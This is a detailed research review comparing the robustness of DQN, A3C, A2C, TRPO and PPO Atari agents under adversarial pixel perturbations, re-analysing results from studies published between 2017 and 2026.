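Lin and colleagues counted an agent as more robust if it collected a larger return under attack, whatever its return had been before. This measure favours the better player. If an A3C agent fell from 10,000 points to 2,000 and a DQN agent fell from 4,000 to 1,500, the A3C agent would count as more robust, although it lost 80 per cent of its score and the DQN agent only 63 per cent. This distortion affects Pong less than the other four games, because no agent can score above 21 and well-trained agents of both kinds come close to that. Pong is also the only game they named as an exception to DQN's greater vulnerability.

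### The disagreement over Pong

Pong was one of the three games on which Huang and colleagues had found DQN clearly weaker. Lin and colleagues don't make clear whether A3C did worse than DQN on Pong or about equally badly. Either result conflicts with Huang and colleagues' finding, but similar performance would be easier to explain.

The experiments differed in many ways:

| | Huang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
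|---|---|---|
| Method | FGSM, a single step | Optimisation, many steps |
| Aim | Make the preferred action less likely | Make the agent prefer its lowest-ranked action |
| Largest change to a pixel | Several budgets, including 0.001 | Search stopped below 0.007 |
| Steps attacked | All | A varying share |
| Network | The same small network for every algorithm | The networks published with DQN (2015 version) and A3C |
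| Agents per game and algorithm | Up to three, chosen from five | Not stated |
| A3C's choice of action | Sampled | Not stated |

The larger perturbations could have hidden a real difference between A3C and DQN. An agent can't score below −21 in Pong, so once both agents lose every point, they look equally weak. Kos and Song's A3C agent already did badly on Pong at a perturbation size of 0.001. Lin and colleagues allowed changes up to seven times as large and chose them to make the agent take the action it ranked worst. A3C may be more robust than DQN to weak attacks but just as vulnerable to strong ones.

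The number of steps in the attack also matters. If A3C's network is less linear than DQN's around a typical Pong frame, the single-step FGSM attack in the February study would have made A3C look more robust than it is, and the March study's longer search would have removed that apparent advantage.

Aiming at the lowest-ranked action probably doesn't explain why A3C looked weaker. Several of Pong's actions have the same effect, and a DQN agent should give these actions nearly equal values. A3C training doesn't push an agent to give them equal probabilities. The agent may almost always use one "up" action and hardly ever the other, so that its lowest-ranked action has the same effect as its most probable one. An attack that made the agent switch between them would not affect its play, which would make A3C look more robust on Pong.

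The softmax temperature doesn't explain the disagreement either. A poor choice of temperature could only have helped DQN withstand the attack in the February study. Lin and colleagues needed the temperature only to decide when to attack. It didn't affect which action they targeted, because a softmax doesn't change which action ranks last.

Lin and colleagues' DQN and A3C agents may have differed in their network layers as well as their training. The 2015 version of DQN has three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units, while the network in the February comparison has two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units. A3C's inventors used the smaller network in some experiments and the larger one in others, and Lin and colleagues did not specify which they copied. Nobody knows which way a difference in layers would shift the result on Pong.

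Chance could also explain it, since another pair of agents might have given the opposite result. Chance could explain the overall ranking in March too. If the two algorithms were equally robust and each game were a fair coin toss, DQN would come out weaker in at least four of five games 19 per cent of the time.

No experiment has isolated the cause. A direct test would be to attack the same Pong-trained DQN and A3C agents with both methods, at 0.001 and at 0.007.

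### How surveys restated the ranking

In *The Faults in Our π*s*, a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, Behzadan and Munir (2018) correctly reported that Huang and colleagues had found DQN more susceptible than TRPO and A3C on Atari games. They then wrote that Lin's experiments also indicated that "DQNs are more vulnerable than A3C agents". They did not mention the exception for Pong, and so presented a finding from most of five games as a general one.

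The two studies agree on less than this suggests. They had only three games in common. Both found DQN weaker on Seaquest, but Huang and colleagues had only one A3C agent for that game. Lin and colleagues also found DQN weaker on Chopper Command, while Huang and colleagues did not list it among the games where the difference stood out. They disagreed on Pong. The remaining games were each tested in only one study, Space Invaders in February and Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert in March.

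Behzadan and Munir also listed Kos and Song's work under attacks on the training process. But Kos and Song ran their noise and timing experiments on a trained agent, and perturbed frames during learning only in the retraining test. The survey's section on attacks against trained agents therefore omits Kos and Song's evidence that A3C fails on Pong at a budget of 0.001.

A 2020 survey, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeats that DQN is more susceptible than TRPO and A3C, citing only Huang and colleagues. It describes Lin and colleagues' two tactics and the 25 per cent figure, but omits their comparison of DQN with A3C and the exception for Pong.

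## A 2021 measurement of DQN and A2C on shared games

Huang and colleagues published most of their 2017 results only as curves. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, published in June 2021, gives exact figures for attacks on DQN agents in seven Atari games and A2C agents in six. One of the attacks is the one-step FGSM attack that Huang and colleagues used. The paper aims to compare attacks, and its discussion of the figures does not cover which training algorithm produces the more robust agent. But five of the games were the same for both algorithms, so the figures offer some evidence on that question.

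### The agents and the attack

The Maryland group trained a DQN agent with two common additions, double DQN and prioritised replay. Ordinary DQN uses the same copy of the network to pick the best next action and to estimate its value, so it tends to pick actions whose values it overestimates, and the errors build up. Double DQN picks the action with the current network and estimates its value with an earlier copy. Prioritised replay trains more often on stored transitions with large prediction errors. Training lasted 6 million frames, with a replay memory of half a million transitions. At test time the agent always took the action with the highest estimated value.

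The A2C agent trained for 10 million frames. Both agents used the hidden layers of the 2015 DQN network. Their amounts of training were much closer than in the 2017 comparison, but they still chose actions differently at test time, with DQN acting greedily and A2C sampling.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* calls the 2017 attack MinBest because it minimises the probability of the agent's best action. The paper follows the procedure of Huang and colleagues, with a single FGSM step and a softmax over DQN's Q-values, but averages each return over 1,000 episodes instead of ten. The DQN returns varied widely in most games, so the greedy agent was not replaying the same episode each time.

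### Five games at unequal budgets

The attacks on DQN and A2C used different budgets. The table gives the results for the shared games. The last column is the fall in return under FGSM divided by the clean return, except in Pong, where the divisor is the difference between the clean return and −21.

| Game | Agent | Budget (ε) | Clean return | Return under noise | Return under FGSM | Share lost to FGSM |
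|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 74% |
| Pong | A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 | 59% |
| Alien | DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 50% |
| Alien | A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,062 | 34% |
| Tutankham | DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 87% |
| Tutankham | A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 139 | 46% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 63% |
| RoadRunner | A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 9,198 | 73% |
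| Seaquest | DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 64% |
| Seaquest | A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 | 80% |

A2C faced the larger attack budget in all five games, yet it lost a smaller share of its score than DQN in Pong, Alien and Tutankham. DQN also lost more points in these three games: 31 against A2C's 24 in Pong, 804 against 553 in Alien, and 197 against 119 in Tutankham. A difference in skill doesn't explain this, because the two agents' clean returns were almost equal in Pong and Alien, and A2C's was higher in Tutankham.

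DQN would be the more robust agent at equal budgets only if its score recovered as the perturbation grew. In Pong, its score would have to rise from −10 at a budget of 0.0002 to about −4 or better at 0.0005. A larger FGSM step can overshoot, so this is possible in principle, but a recovery of that size is unlikely at such small budgets. In another game, BankHeist, the group's A2C agent lost more when the budget tripled.

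The losses in Seaquest and RoadRunner don't show whether DQN or A2C was more vulnerable. A2C lost the larger share in both games, but its attack budget was ten times DQN's in Seaquest and four times DQN's in RoadRunner. If damage grew in proportion to the budget, A2C would have lost only about 8 per cent in Seaquest and 18 per cent in RoadRunner at DQN's budget of 0.0005, far less than DQN did. But damage often rises steeply and then levels off. That pattern would also fit the figures, and A2C might then have lost nearly as much at 0.0005 as it did at the larger budgets.

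A2C always had the larger budget, so the comparison could show that DQN was weaker but not that A2C was weaker. The Maryland group do not explain how they chose the budgets. They may have needed larger ones to do visible damage to A2C, which would itself suggest that A2C agents were more robust, or they may have picked budgets that brought out the differences between attacks. They also plotted returns over a range of budgets for three games per algorithm, but used the curves to compare attacks, not to compare DQN with A2C.

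All of DQN's budgets in the table are below the 0.001 that Huang's group highlighted. The smallest, 0.0002, is about a twentieth of one grey level on an 8-bit screen. Only A2C's budgets for RoadRunner and Seaquest are large enough to change a pixel after rounding to whole grey levels, and RoadRunner's is barely large enough.

With 1,000 episodes, luck within a game hardly matters. In Alien, the DQN agent lost 251 points more than the A2C agent, and the standard error of that difference is only about 32 points if the episodes were independent. Luck in training could still affect the comparison, because the Maryland group does not state how many agents it trained for each game and algorithm. If it trained one of each, and the algorithms were equally robust, DQN would lose more in at least three of five games half the time at equal budgets. A2C's larger budgets make that outcome less likely,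 but it is unclear by how much.

For Pong, the 2021 figures agree with the finding by Huang's group that DQN was clearly weaker, which Lin's group did not find. Because the agents and code were new, this agreement is stronger evidence than a rerun of the 2017 programs would be. For Seaquest, where both 2017 studies found DQN weaker, the FGSM figures neither support nor contradict that finding.

Furong Huang's lab at UMD has released trained DQN and A2C victim agents, together with the attackers, in its *PA-AD* repository. (Furong Huang is the last author of the 2021 work, and Sandy Huang led the 2017 study.) Other researchers could use weights like these to attack both agents at the same budget, or with both playing greedily, without training anything.

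### Noise of the same size

The Maryland group ran a random-noise control for every agent, including DQN, for which the 2017 studies had reported none. The noise randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by the full budget, so it matched FGSM in size and differed only in direction.

On Pong, DQN's return stayed at 21 under noise and fell to −10 under FGSM. In twelve of the thirteen combinations of game and algorithm, noise changed the return by less than 5 per cent, and sometimes raised it. FGSM's damage in those twelve cases therefore comes from the calculated direction of the perturbation.

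The exception is DQN on Seaquest, which lost 2,473 points, or 23 per cent of its score, to noise of about an eighth of a grey level. That is more than a third of the 6,830 points it lost to FGSM. A2C lost nothing on Seaquest under noise ten times as large, so DQN was less robust to noise on this game, though the two agents cannot be ranked on it for FGSM.

The two agents are hard to compare, however, because DQN scored six times as much. In Seaquest, that probably means longer episodes with more chances to make a fatal mistake. A2C's clean returns barely varied, with a standard deviation of 70 points around a mean of 1,752. This could mean that the agent never learned to surface and ran out of air at about the same point each time, though the Maryland group do not describe how it played. Noise may have less effect on an agent with a short, fixed routine.

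### FGSM as an upper bound on the worst case

An agent's worst-case return at a given budget is the lowest average return that any perturbations within the budget can cause. FGSM is one way of choosing those perturbations, so the return it produces can't be lower than the worst case:

worst-case return = min R(h) ≤ R(FGSM).

Here h is any rule that turns each input into another one within the budget, R(h) is the agent's average return when it sees the altered inputs, and the minimum is over all such rules. The FGSM figures for Pong imply that DQN's worst-case return is −10 or lower at a budget of 0.0002, and A2C's is −4 or lower at 0.0005. Those two bounds alone don't show which agent's worst-case return is lower, since A2C's could be as low as −21.

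Even when a single step serves FGSM's aim of making the agent's preferred action less likely, the attack may miss the worst case, because pursuing that aim at every moment need not lead to the lowest score. The Maryland group proved this with a small decision problem. Suppose an agent can leave by a safe exit worth 6 points or enter a room where the right action earns 10 points and the wrong one earns nothing. It enters with probability 0.8 and then acts correctly with probability 0.9, so it averages 8.4 points. An attacker can shift the first probability by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.5.

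Inside the room, the attacker cuts the chance of the right action to 0.4, so the room is now worth 4 points. At the entrance, the agent prefers to go in. The 2017 attack lowers the probability of entering to 0.6, which sends the agent to the safe exit more often and gives an average of 4.8 points. An attacker who plans ahead instead raises the probability of entering to 1, which lowers the average to 4.

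Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same conclusion with an agent on a grid. The best route and the most harmful route pass through the same square, and both continue to the right. An attack that discourages the agent's preferred move in every square makes it less likely to move right from that square, and therefore less likely to reach the worst outcome.

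*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats finding the worst-case attack as a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker is the player and the fixed agent is part of the game. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, so the best possible attacker brings the agent to its worst-case return. In one example, the agent used an exact table of values instead of a neural network, and a trained attacker could still make it walk into a trap repeatedly. A low worst-case return can therefore come from the task as well as from the network, although Zhang and colleagues thought the network was probably the main weakness in Atari games.

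Their method is hard to apply to Atari because the attacker has to choose a change for every pixel. When the Maryland group tried it, it did little more than random noise. DQN's return on Seaquest was 8,152 under the attack and 8,177 under noise. In the group's own attack, PA-AD, the attacker learns only which way to push the agent's choice of action, and an FGSM step computes the pixel changes. PA-AD lowered the return further than the 2017 attack did in all thirteen cases.

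The group also tested a ten-step attack that Korkmaz proposed in 2020. It has the same aim as the 2017 attack but uses momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The table below gives the share of the score lost to each attack at the same budgets as before.

| Game | DQN, one step | DQN, ten steps | DQN, learned | A2C, one step | A2C, ten steps | A2C, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
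| Pong | 74% | 83% | 100% | 59% | 76% | 80% |
| Alien | 50% | 52% | 84% | 34% | 42% | 69% |
| Tutankham | 87% | 89% | 100% | 46% | 48% | 72% |
| RoadRunner | 63% | 66% | 100% | 73% | 84% | 92% |
| Seaquest | 64% | 78% | 78% | 80% | 90% | over 99% |

The 2017 ranking is open to the doubt that a single-step attack might make policy-gradient agents look more robust than they are. The ten-step results partly support this doubt. On Pong, the extra steps hurt A2C more than DQN and halved the difference between them. The difference shrank by about a third on Alien and stayed the same on Tutankham. DQN still lost the larger share of its score in all three games, despite the smaller attack budgets used against it.

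Under the learned attack, DQN scored −21 in Pong and 0 in both Tutankham and RoadRunner. These are the lowest possible returns, so they are DQN's exact worst case in these games. The worst case is the same at any larger budget, because the attacker can still choose a smaller perturbation. At the budgets A2C faced, its worst case in these games can therefore equal DQN's but can't be lower. This includes RoadRunner, where the one-step figures could not separate the two agents. DQN scored 0 there at a budget of 0.0005, while A2C kept 2,773 points at 0.002.

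A2C may have kept some of its score because the attack on it was weaker. DQN acts greedily, so the pixel step only has to make one chosen action rank highest. A2C samples its actions, so the attack has to shift a whole set of probabilities. For that case the Maryland group solved an easier approximation of the problem, which may miss the best perturbation. However, they trained the attackers of A2C for 10 million frames and those of DQN for only 5 million.

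Learned attacks also depend heavily on their settings. The Maryland group tried 216 combinations of settings for PA-AD against a simulated walking robot whose return without an attack was 4,472. About a tenth of the combinations reduced the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000. For the Atari attackers, the group gives one learning rate per victim algorithm and doesn't mention a similar search.

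Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one training method often fail against another. They used simulated robots, not Atari games, and tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, while earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. If the same holds for Atari, a wider search could lower A2C's returns further, but not DQN's in Pong, Tutankham or RoadRunner, where they were already at the minimum.

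## PPO tested beside DQN and A2C

PPO came out too late for the 2017 comparisons, and the Maryland group's Atari tests covered only DQN and A2C. Tekgul, Marchal and two colleagues attacked all three in a study first posted in June 2021 and last revised in September 2022. They compared attacks rather than training algorithms, because they wanted to show that an attacker can work fast enough to disrupt a game in progress. But their DQN, PPO and A2C agents all faced the same attacks at the same budgets, unlike the Maryland group's agents.

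### Nine agents on three games

The games were Pong, Breakout and Freeway. In Breakout the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Freeway the player walks a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back.

Tekgul and Marchal trained nine agents, one for each combination of game and algorithm. They based all three training programs on OpenAI Baselines and used the 2015 DQN network and the same preprocessing throughout. This removes the problem of unrelated code that affected the 2017 comparison. In describing the set-up, they do not say how long they trained each algorithm or whether PPO and A2C sampled their actions during the tests.

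The budgets ranged from 0 to 0.01, and each plotted return averages ten episodes with different random seeds. Besides FGSM, which needs a new gradient for every input, Tekgul and Marchal tried four attacks that compute one pattern and add it to many inputs. Two of these, OSFW and OSFW(U), average the gradients over a sequence of inputs and take the sign of the result. OSFW, from Xiao and colleagues, computes a new pattern at the start of each episode, while OSFW(U) computes its pattern once and uses it in every later episode.

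The remaining two, UAP-S and UAP-O, search for a pattern. The attacker records one episode, copies the agent's network, and keeps the situations in which the agent most strongly prefers some actions over others. The attacker then goes through these situations one by one and, whenever the current pattern fails to change the agent's action, adds the smallest change that does, within the budget. The search stops once the pattern changes the action in 95 per cent of the situations, or after a set number of rounds. UAP-S allows a different pattern on each of the four stacked frames, while UAP-O uses the same one on all four.

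FGSM did the most damage overall, removing up to 100 per cent of the return even at very small budgets. Random noise caused no significant drop. At a budget of 0.01, the calculated attacks destroyed the performance of every agent except PPO on Freeway. Tekgul and Marchal report that FGSM at that budget cut DQN's return from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

A budget that ruins nearly every agent can't show which is more robust, so any difference has to appear at smaller budgets. Tekgul and Marchal plotted the three algorithms' returns at those budgets but did not tabulate them or comment on which agent failed first. Only a narrow part of such a plot is informative, because the budgets at which the Maryland group's DQN and A2C agents were already losing at Pong all lie in the first twentieth of an axis that ends at 0.01.

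The only firm result below a budget of 0.01 is that UAP-S cut the return of each of the nine agents by more than half at budgets of 0.004 (about one grey level) and above. Each PPO agent's worst-case return at one grey level is therefore less than half of its clean return. PPO might still resist attack better than DQN at budgets well below that.

The attacker's search times at a budget of 0.01, shown in the table, give a faint hint about Pong.

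| Agent | One FGSM step | Search for UAP-S | Search for UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.3 ms | 36 s | 138 s |
| PPO | 2.1 ms | 42 s | 138 s |
| A2C | 2.1 ms | 11 s | 56 s |

The UAP-S search took less than a third as long for A2C as for DQN, even though a gradient takes longer to compute for A2C. Measured in FGSM steps, the A2C search took about a fifth of the work. This could be because A2C's choices are easier to overturn. If so, A2C was the easiest of the three agents to fool with a fixed pattern on Pong, and PPO was much closer to DQN. However, search time also depends on how many situations the attacker recorded and kept, and it varied a lot between searches, with a standard deviation of 21 seconds for UAP-S on DQN.

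### The PPO agent on Freeway

Tekgul and Marchal do not say which attacks left the PPO agent with some of its score on Freeway. They report that OSFW's results varied widely on this agent, which they attribute to the attack not gathering enough information at the start of an episode to produce a pattern that worked for the rest of it. That explanation would point to a weakness of OSFW rather than a strength of PPO.

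Their tests of a detector also support this. The detector learns which actions normally follow one another and raises an alarm when an episode departs from that pattern. For PPO on Freeway at a budget of 0.01, it caught every episode attacked with FGSM, UAP-S or UAP-O, but only half of those attacked with OSFW and 60 per cent of those attacked with OSFW(U). OSFW and OSFW(U), which average gradients, may therefore have changed the agent's play the least. The evidence is indirect, because the detector can also miss strong attacks. It missed a fifth of the FGSM episodes against DQN on Freeway, even though DQN scored nothing under that attack.

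Whichever attacks failed, the agent was not robust in any strong sense, since UAP-S took more than half of its return.

Sampling actions may also help an agent keep scoring on Freeway under attack. Moving forward is nearly always reasonable, and a collision delays the agent but doesn't end the game. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "up" from 0.98 to 0.45 and raises "down" to 0.50. A greedy agent would never cross, while one that samples would still cross occasionally. But if both policy-gradient agents sampled, this can't be the whole explanation, because A2C lost its entire score on the same game.

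PPO's training could also make the agent look robust only because the attacker's loss function fails. If the agent becomes so sure of "up" that its probability rounds to exactly 1, the loss −log π(â|x) has a gradient of zero, and a gradient attack leaves the frame unchanged. An attacker could avoid this by using the raw action scores, before the softmax. Nobody has reported testing the Freeway agent with an attack on the raw scores.

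Only one of the nine agents stood out, and by chance alone it would be a PPO agent one time in three.

### Policy or critic

Huang and colleagues attacked the policy itself in A3C and TRPO. Tekgul and Marchal describe a different approach for PPO and A2C, which affects how much their results reveal about these algorithms.

For DQN, Tekgul and Marchal's attacker copies the network that produces the Q-values. For PPO and A2C, they write that the attacker copies the critic, the part of the network that estimates V(s), and gets a Q-value for each action by calculating V(s) for that action. This is puzzling, because V(s) depends only on the state, so all k actions would get the same value. Their softmax probabilities would then be 1/k at every input, the loss would always be log k, its gradient would be zero, and FGSM would do nothing. The attack severely reduced these agents' performance, so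 the program can't have worked that way.

The attacker could instead try each action and evaluate the situation it leads to. That requires a copy of the game that can return to an earlier moment, but Tekgul and Marchal assume the attacker can't go back.

Another possibility is that the attack simply lowered V(s). Their formula for OSFW(U) uses the loss −log Q(s, â), and putting V(s) in the place of Q(s, â) gives −log V(s), which rises as V falls. Such an attack makes the agent's situation look worse to the critic, but the critic doesn't choose the action. If z(a) is the policy's raw score for action a, a small perturbation η changes the lead of the preferred action â over a rival b by about

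[∇ₓ z(â) − ∇ₓ z(b)] · η.

An attack on the policy picks the perturbation η to weaken the agent's preference for a good move. An attack on the critic uses η = −ε · sign(∇ₓ V), which can weaken that preference, leave it unchanged or even strengthen it. In practice, attacking the critic often does some harm, because the policy and the critic usually share most of their layers, so disturbing the shared features affects both.

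The program most likely used the policy's own action scores where the text has Q-values. The UAP search checks whether the pattern has changed the agent's action, which is impossible with a critic that gives one number. Tekgul and Marchal also describe a separate version of the search, based on V(s), for simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities rather than choices from a list. Their slides from the 2022 ESORICS security conference also use Q(s, a) for games and V(s) for robots. But the usual forms of PPO and A2C don't learn a Q-function, so the slides don't show which output the attack used.

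They acknowledged that lowering V(s) need not make the robot agents choose a worse action. Attacks on the robots that relied on the critic alone needed a budget of 0.2 or more to be effective. That figure can't be compared with 0.01 on Atari, because the robots' inputs are physical measurements, not pixels.

If the attack went through the critic, it was badly aimed at PPO and A2C, and both agents' scores would fall at least as far under an equally strong attack aimed at the policy. The finding that PPO collapses on Pong and Breakout therefore holds either way. But any sign that PPO is sturdier than DQN, including its remaining score on Freeway, becomes less certain.

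### Attackers without the target's weights

Two years earlier, Inkawhich, Chen and Li had attacked DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). None of their attackers had the target's weights. The strongest had access to the game and trained an identical agent, then transferred perturbations from it to the target, as in the 2017 transfer tests.

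The other attackers could only watch the target play, so each used a stand-in model. An "imitator" was trained on screens and actions to predict the agent's next action, an "assessor" on screens and rewards to predict the rest of the return, and a "psychic" on screens alone to predict the next frame. The attacker then computed an FGSM step, or several steps with momentum, on the stand-in.

Before attacking, Inkawhich and colleagues found that small uniform noise significantly lowered the scores of ordinary agents. They thought Atari's clean, repetitive images had led the networks to overfit. To make sure that any drop in score came from the calculated direction of the perturbation, they attacked only agents that had trained with random noise added to their inputs. They plotted returns averaged over ten episodes at each of five perturbation budgets, with separate plots for DQN and PPO, but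 gave no table of values. They did not compare the robustness of the two algorithms.

The attacks significantly reduced the scores of both DQN and PPO. The imitator did about as much damage as the identical agent in all four games, although its network was smaller than the target's. The psychic was usually weaker but roughly matched the others on Breakout. So PPO agents that had learned to cope with noise still failed under perturbations computed on a different network by an attacker who had never played the game. Kos and Song found that noise training protected an A3C agent against some levels of FGSM, but it may not help DQN and PPO equally. A ranking taken from the plots would therefore apply only to noise-trained agents.

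The assessor, which predicts value, provides the nearest Atari evidence on attacks through a critic. The attacker treats the assessor's prediction plus a small constant as the correct answer. If the constant is positive, increasing the error means lowering the predicted value, so the step is −ε · sign(∇ₓ V). This lowered the agents' scores, but it generally needed a larger budget than the imitator to do the same harm. Inkawhich and colleagues suspected that the assessor was less accurate, because exact returns are hard to predict when rewards are rare and variable. The assessor also shared no layers with the target's policy, unlike the critic of a typical PPO agent. Even so, the result fits the expectation that attacking a value estimate changes an agent's actions less efficiently.

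Inkawhich and colleagues found that the momentum attack's repeated steps worked little better than a single step, and suggested that they fit the perturbation too closely to the stand-in network. The Maryland group found that ten steps did more harm than one, but its attacker used the target's own network, so the two results don't conflict.

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) attacked DQN, A2C and Rainbow, a value-based agent that adds several improvements to DQN. They did not test PPO. In one experiment, they trained a network on recordings of a DQN agent to predict its next ten actions, then used it to perturb a single frame so that an A2C or Rainbow agent would act differently several steps later. This worked better against A2C than against Rainbow on both Pong and Space Invaders, contrary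 to the usual ranking of vulnerability.

The test gives little information about returns, because an attack counted as a success if it changed the chosen later action, and Zhao and colleagues report that such changes often did little harm to the score. The attack budget was 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. Zhao and colleagues turned off random exploration but did not specify whether A2C still sampled its actions. If it did, some of its later actions would have differed without any attack. The predictor had also learned from a DQN agent, which should if anything have favoured attacks on Rainbow, since Rainbow is more closely related to DQN. Zhao and colleagues explained the result only by saying that Rainbow is the more complex algorithm.

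When Zhao and colleagues attacked to lower the score, they noted no such difference between the algorithms. FGSM and PGD changed more actions than Gaussian noise of the same size but did not reduce the return significantly more. On Pong, a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.8 was enough to make the agent fail. This is a typical change of about 0.01 per pixel over one 84 by 84 frame. Tekgul and Marchal found that noise at budgets up to 0.01 did little on Pong, but the two groups trained their own agents, and some agents may tolerate noise better than others. A perturbation computed on an imperfect predictor also loses much of its advantage over noise, so Zhao and colleagues' result does not undermine the white-box findings.

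### How often a single step changes PPO's action

*Reinforcement Learning Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a small code project by the programmer davide97l, tests PPO's policy more directly. It applies a one-step gradient-sign attack with a budget of 0.01 to PPO agents on seven Atari games, including Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The attack succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of the inputs in every game. Forcing a particular action was harder, with success rates between 34 and 80 per cent. This second test needs a separate output for each action, so it must have used the policy and not the critic.

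These figures are success rates on single inputs, not returns. With the same budget, a 100-step attack should force an action chosen by the attacker at least as often as a single-step attack, but on Seaquest its success rate was only 50 per cent, against 80 per cent for the single step. Either the sample was small or the longer attack was poorly tuned. Neither problem is likely to explain a rate near 100 per cent in all seven games.

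At 0.01, PPO is as fragile as DQN and A2C on Pong and Breakout, and its limit on policy updates gave it no visible protection. The tests from 2019 to 2022 don't establish whether it is more or less robust than they are at 0.001 and below, where the other comparisons showed differences. A test published in 2026 is more useful here because it includes PPO alongside DQN, A3C and TRPO.

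## A 2026 test of DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO together

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents trained with each of the four algorithms on six Atari games: Breakout, Qbert and the four games from the 2017 comparison. They used the same small network as Huang and colleagues, so their experiment nearly repeats that comparison with PPO added. They wanted to demonstrate a new attack and don't discuss which training algorithm produces the most robust agent, but they list each agent's return under FGSM, one of eight existing attacks they used as baselines.

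### Nearly equal losses on Breakout

The table gives the Breakout results for attacks that use the target's own weights.

| Algorithm | Clean return | Return under FGSM | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 355.83 ± 0.89 | 34.30 ± 3.78 | 90.4% |
| A3C | 384.52 ± 1.45 | 35.45 ± 4.05 | 90.8% |
| TRPO | 415.64 ± 2.73 | 34.58 ± 4.54 | 91.7% |
| PPO | 426.58 ± 2.14 | 40.56 ± 3.82 | 90.5% |

TRPO lost the largest share, followed by A3C, PPO and DQN. DQN was the most fragile in 2017 and is the least fragile here, but the largest and smallest losses differ by only 1.3 percentage points.

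Each figure is an average over ten evaluation runs. Each run must have included several games, because Breakout scores are whole numbers and ten single games can't average 35.45. The spreads therefore understate how much the score varied from one game to the next. He and colleagues describe the spreads as standard deviations, so the difference between DQN and TRPO is about 2.7 standard errors, more than luck within games would usually produce. The paper does not state how many trained agents each figure is based on, so luck in training can't be ruled out as the cause. If there was one agent per algorithm and no real difference between algorithms, DQN would come last one time in four by chance.

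The perturbation budget for FGSM is also uncertain. He and colleagues limited the perturbations in their own attack to a Euclidean length of 1.5 on Atari. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is a change of about 0.009 per value, or 2.3 grey levels, when spread evenly over the 28,224 input values. They give no separate budget for FGSM, but they describe its perturbations as visibly noisy, so its budget may have been larger. They also attribute FGSM's running time to computing gradients in multiple steps, which would make it an iterated attack (PGD) instead of the one-step attack used in 2017.

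Even 0.009 is nine times the budget that Huang and colleagues highlighted, and it is close to the 0.01 at which Tekgul and Marchal's attacks ruined every agent except PPO on Freeway. DQN could be more fragile than the others at 0.001 and the difference could still disappear at a budget this large, so the Breakout result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2017 ranking.

### The other five games

The next table gives the share of its clean return that each agent lost to FGSM. For Pong, it gives the loss as a share of the gap between the clean return and −21.

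| Game | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90.4% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| Pong | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| Chopper Command | 88.7% | 87.9% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Seaquest | 99.3% | 97.7% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Qbert | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Space Invaders | 87.7% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 91.0% |

DQN lost the largest share in two of the six games, Chopper Command and Seaquest. If the four algorithms were equally fragile, it would do so in one or two games by chance. Average losses across the six games range from 93.6 per cent for PPO to 93.9 per cent for DQN.

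Of the three games where Huang and colleagues found DQN clearly weaker, only Seaquest shows the same pattern. Even there, all the agents had stopped playing sensibly under FGSM. DQN scored 17 points and the others 65 to 78, while random play earns about 110.

Space Invaders has the same problem, since random play earns about 179 points and none of the four agents scored more than 149 under attack. DQN ranks as the weakest agent by points left (124) but the strongest by share of score lost, because it started with 1,005 points and PPO started with 1,653.

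The Qbert figure for PPO depends on correcting an apparent misprint. The results table lists a clean return of 2,458.68, but the text gives 24,583.68. The larger number is almost certainly right, because the PPO agent still scored 6,340 under a weakly trained version of the new attack. With the smaller number, PPO's loss would be 91 per cent, and PPO would wrongly appear to be by far the most robust agent on Qbert.

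### Other attacks change the order

The attack that He and colleagues propose uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to choose each perturbation based on recent frames and earlier perturbations. The transformer learns from recordings of attacked games and favours the perturbations that it predicts will reduce the agent's reward the most.

On Breakout, this attack cut every agent's return by 97.9 to 98.6 per cent. TRPO again lost the most, and A3C now lost the least. Across all nine attacks, TRPO lost the largest share four times, A3C three times, and DQN and PPO once each. DQN lost the smallest share four times. These results fit poorly with the idea that DQN is generally the weakest, although they are not independent, because all nine attacks were tested on the same agents.

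The Pong results show more clearly how much the choice of attack matters. The table compares FGSM and the new attack with PA-AD, the learned attack from the Maryland group's 2021 study, and AdvRL-GAN, which trains a second network to generate perturbations.

| Attack on Pong | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −20.31 | −20.35 | −20.48 | −19.56 |
| PA-AD | −21.00 | −19.80 | −9.98 | −10.08 |
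| AdvRL-GAN | −12.44 | −11.18 | −18.40 | −20.12 |
| New attack | −20.96 | −20.61 | −19.97 | −19.87 |

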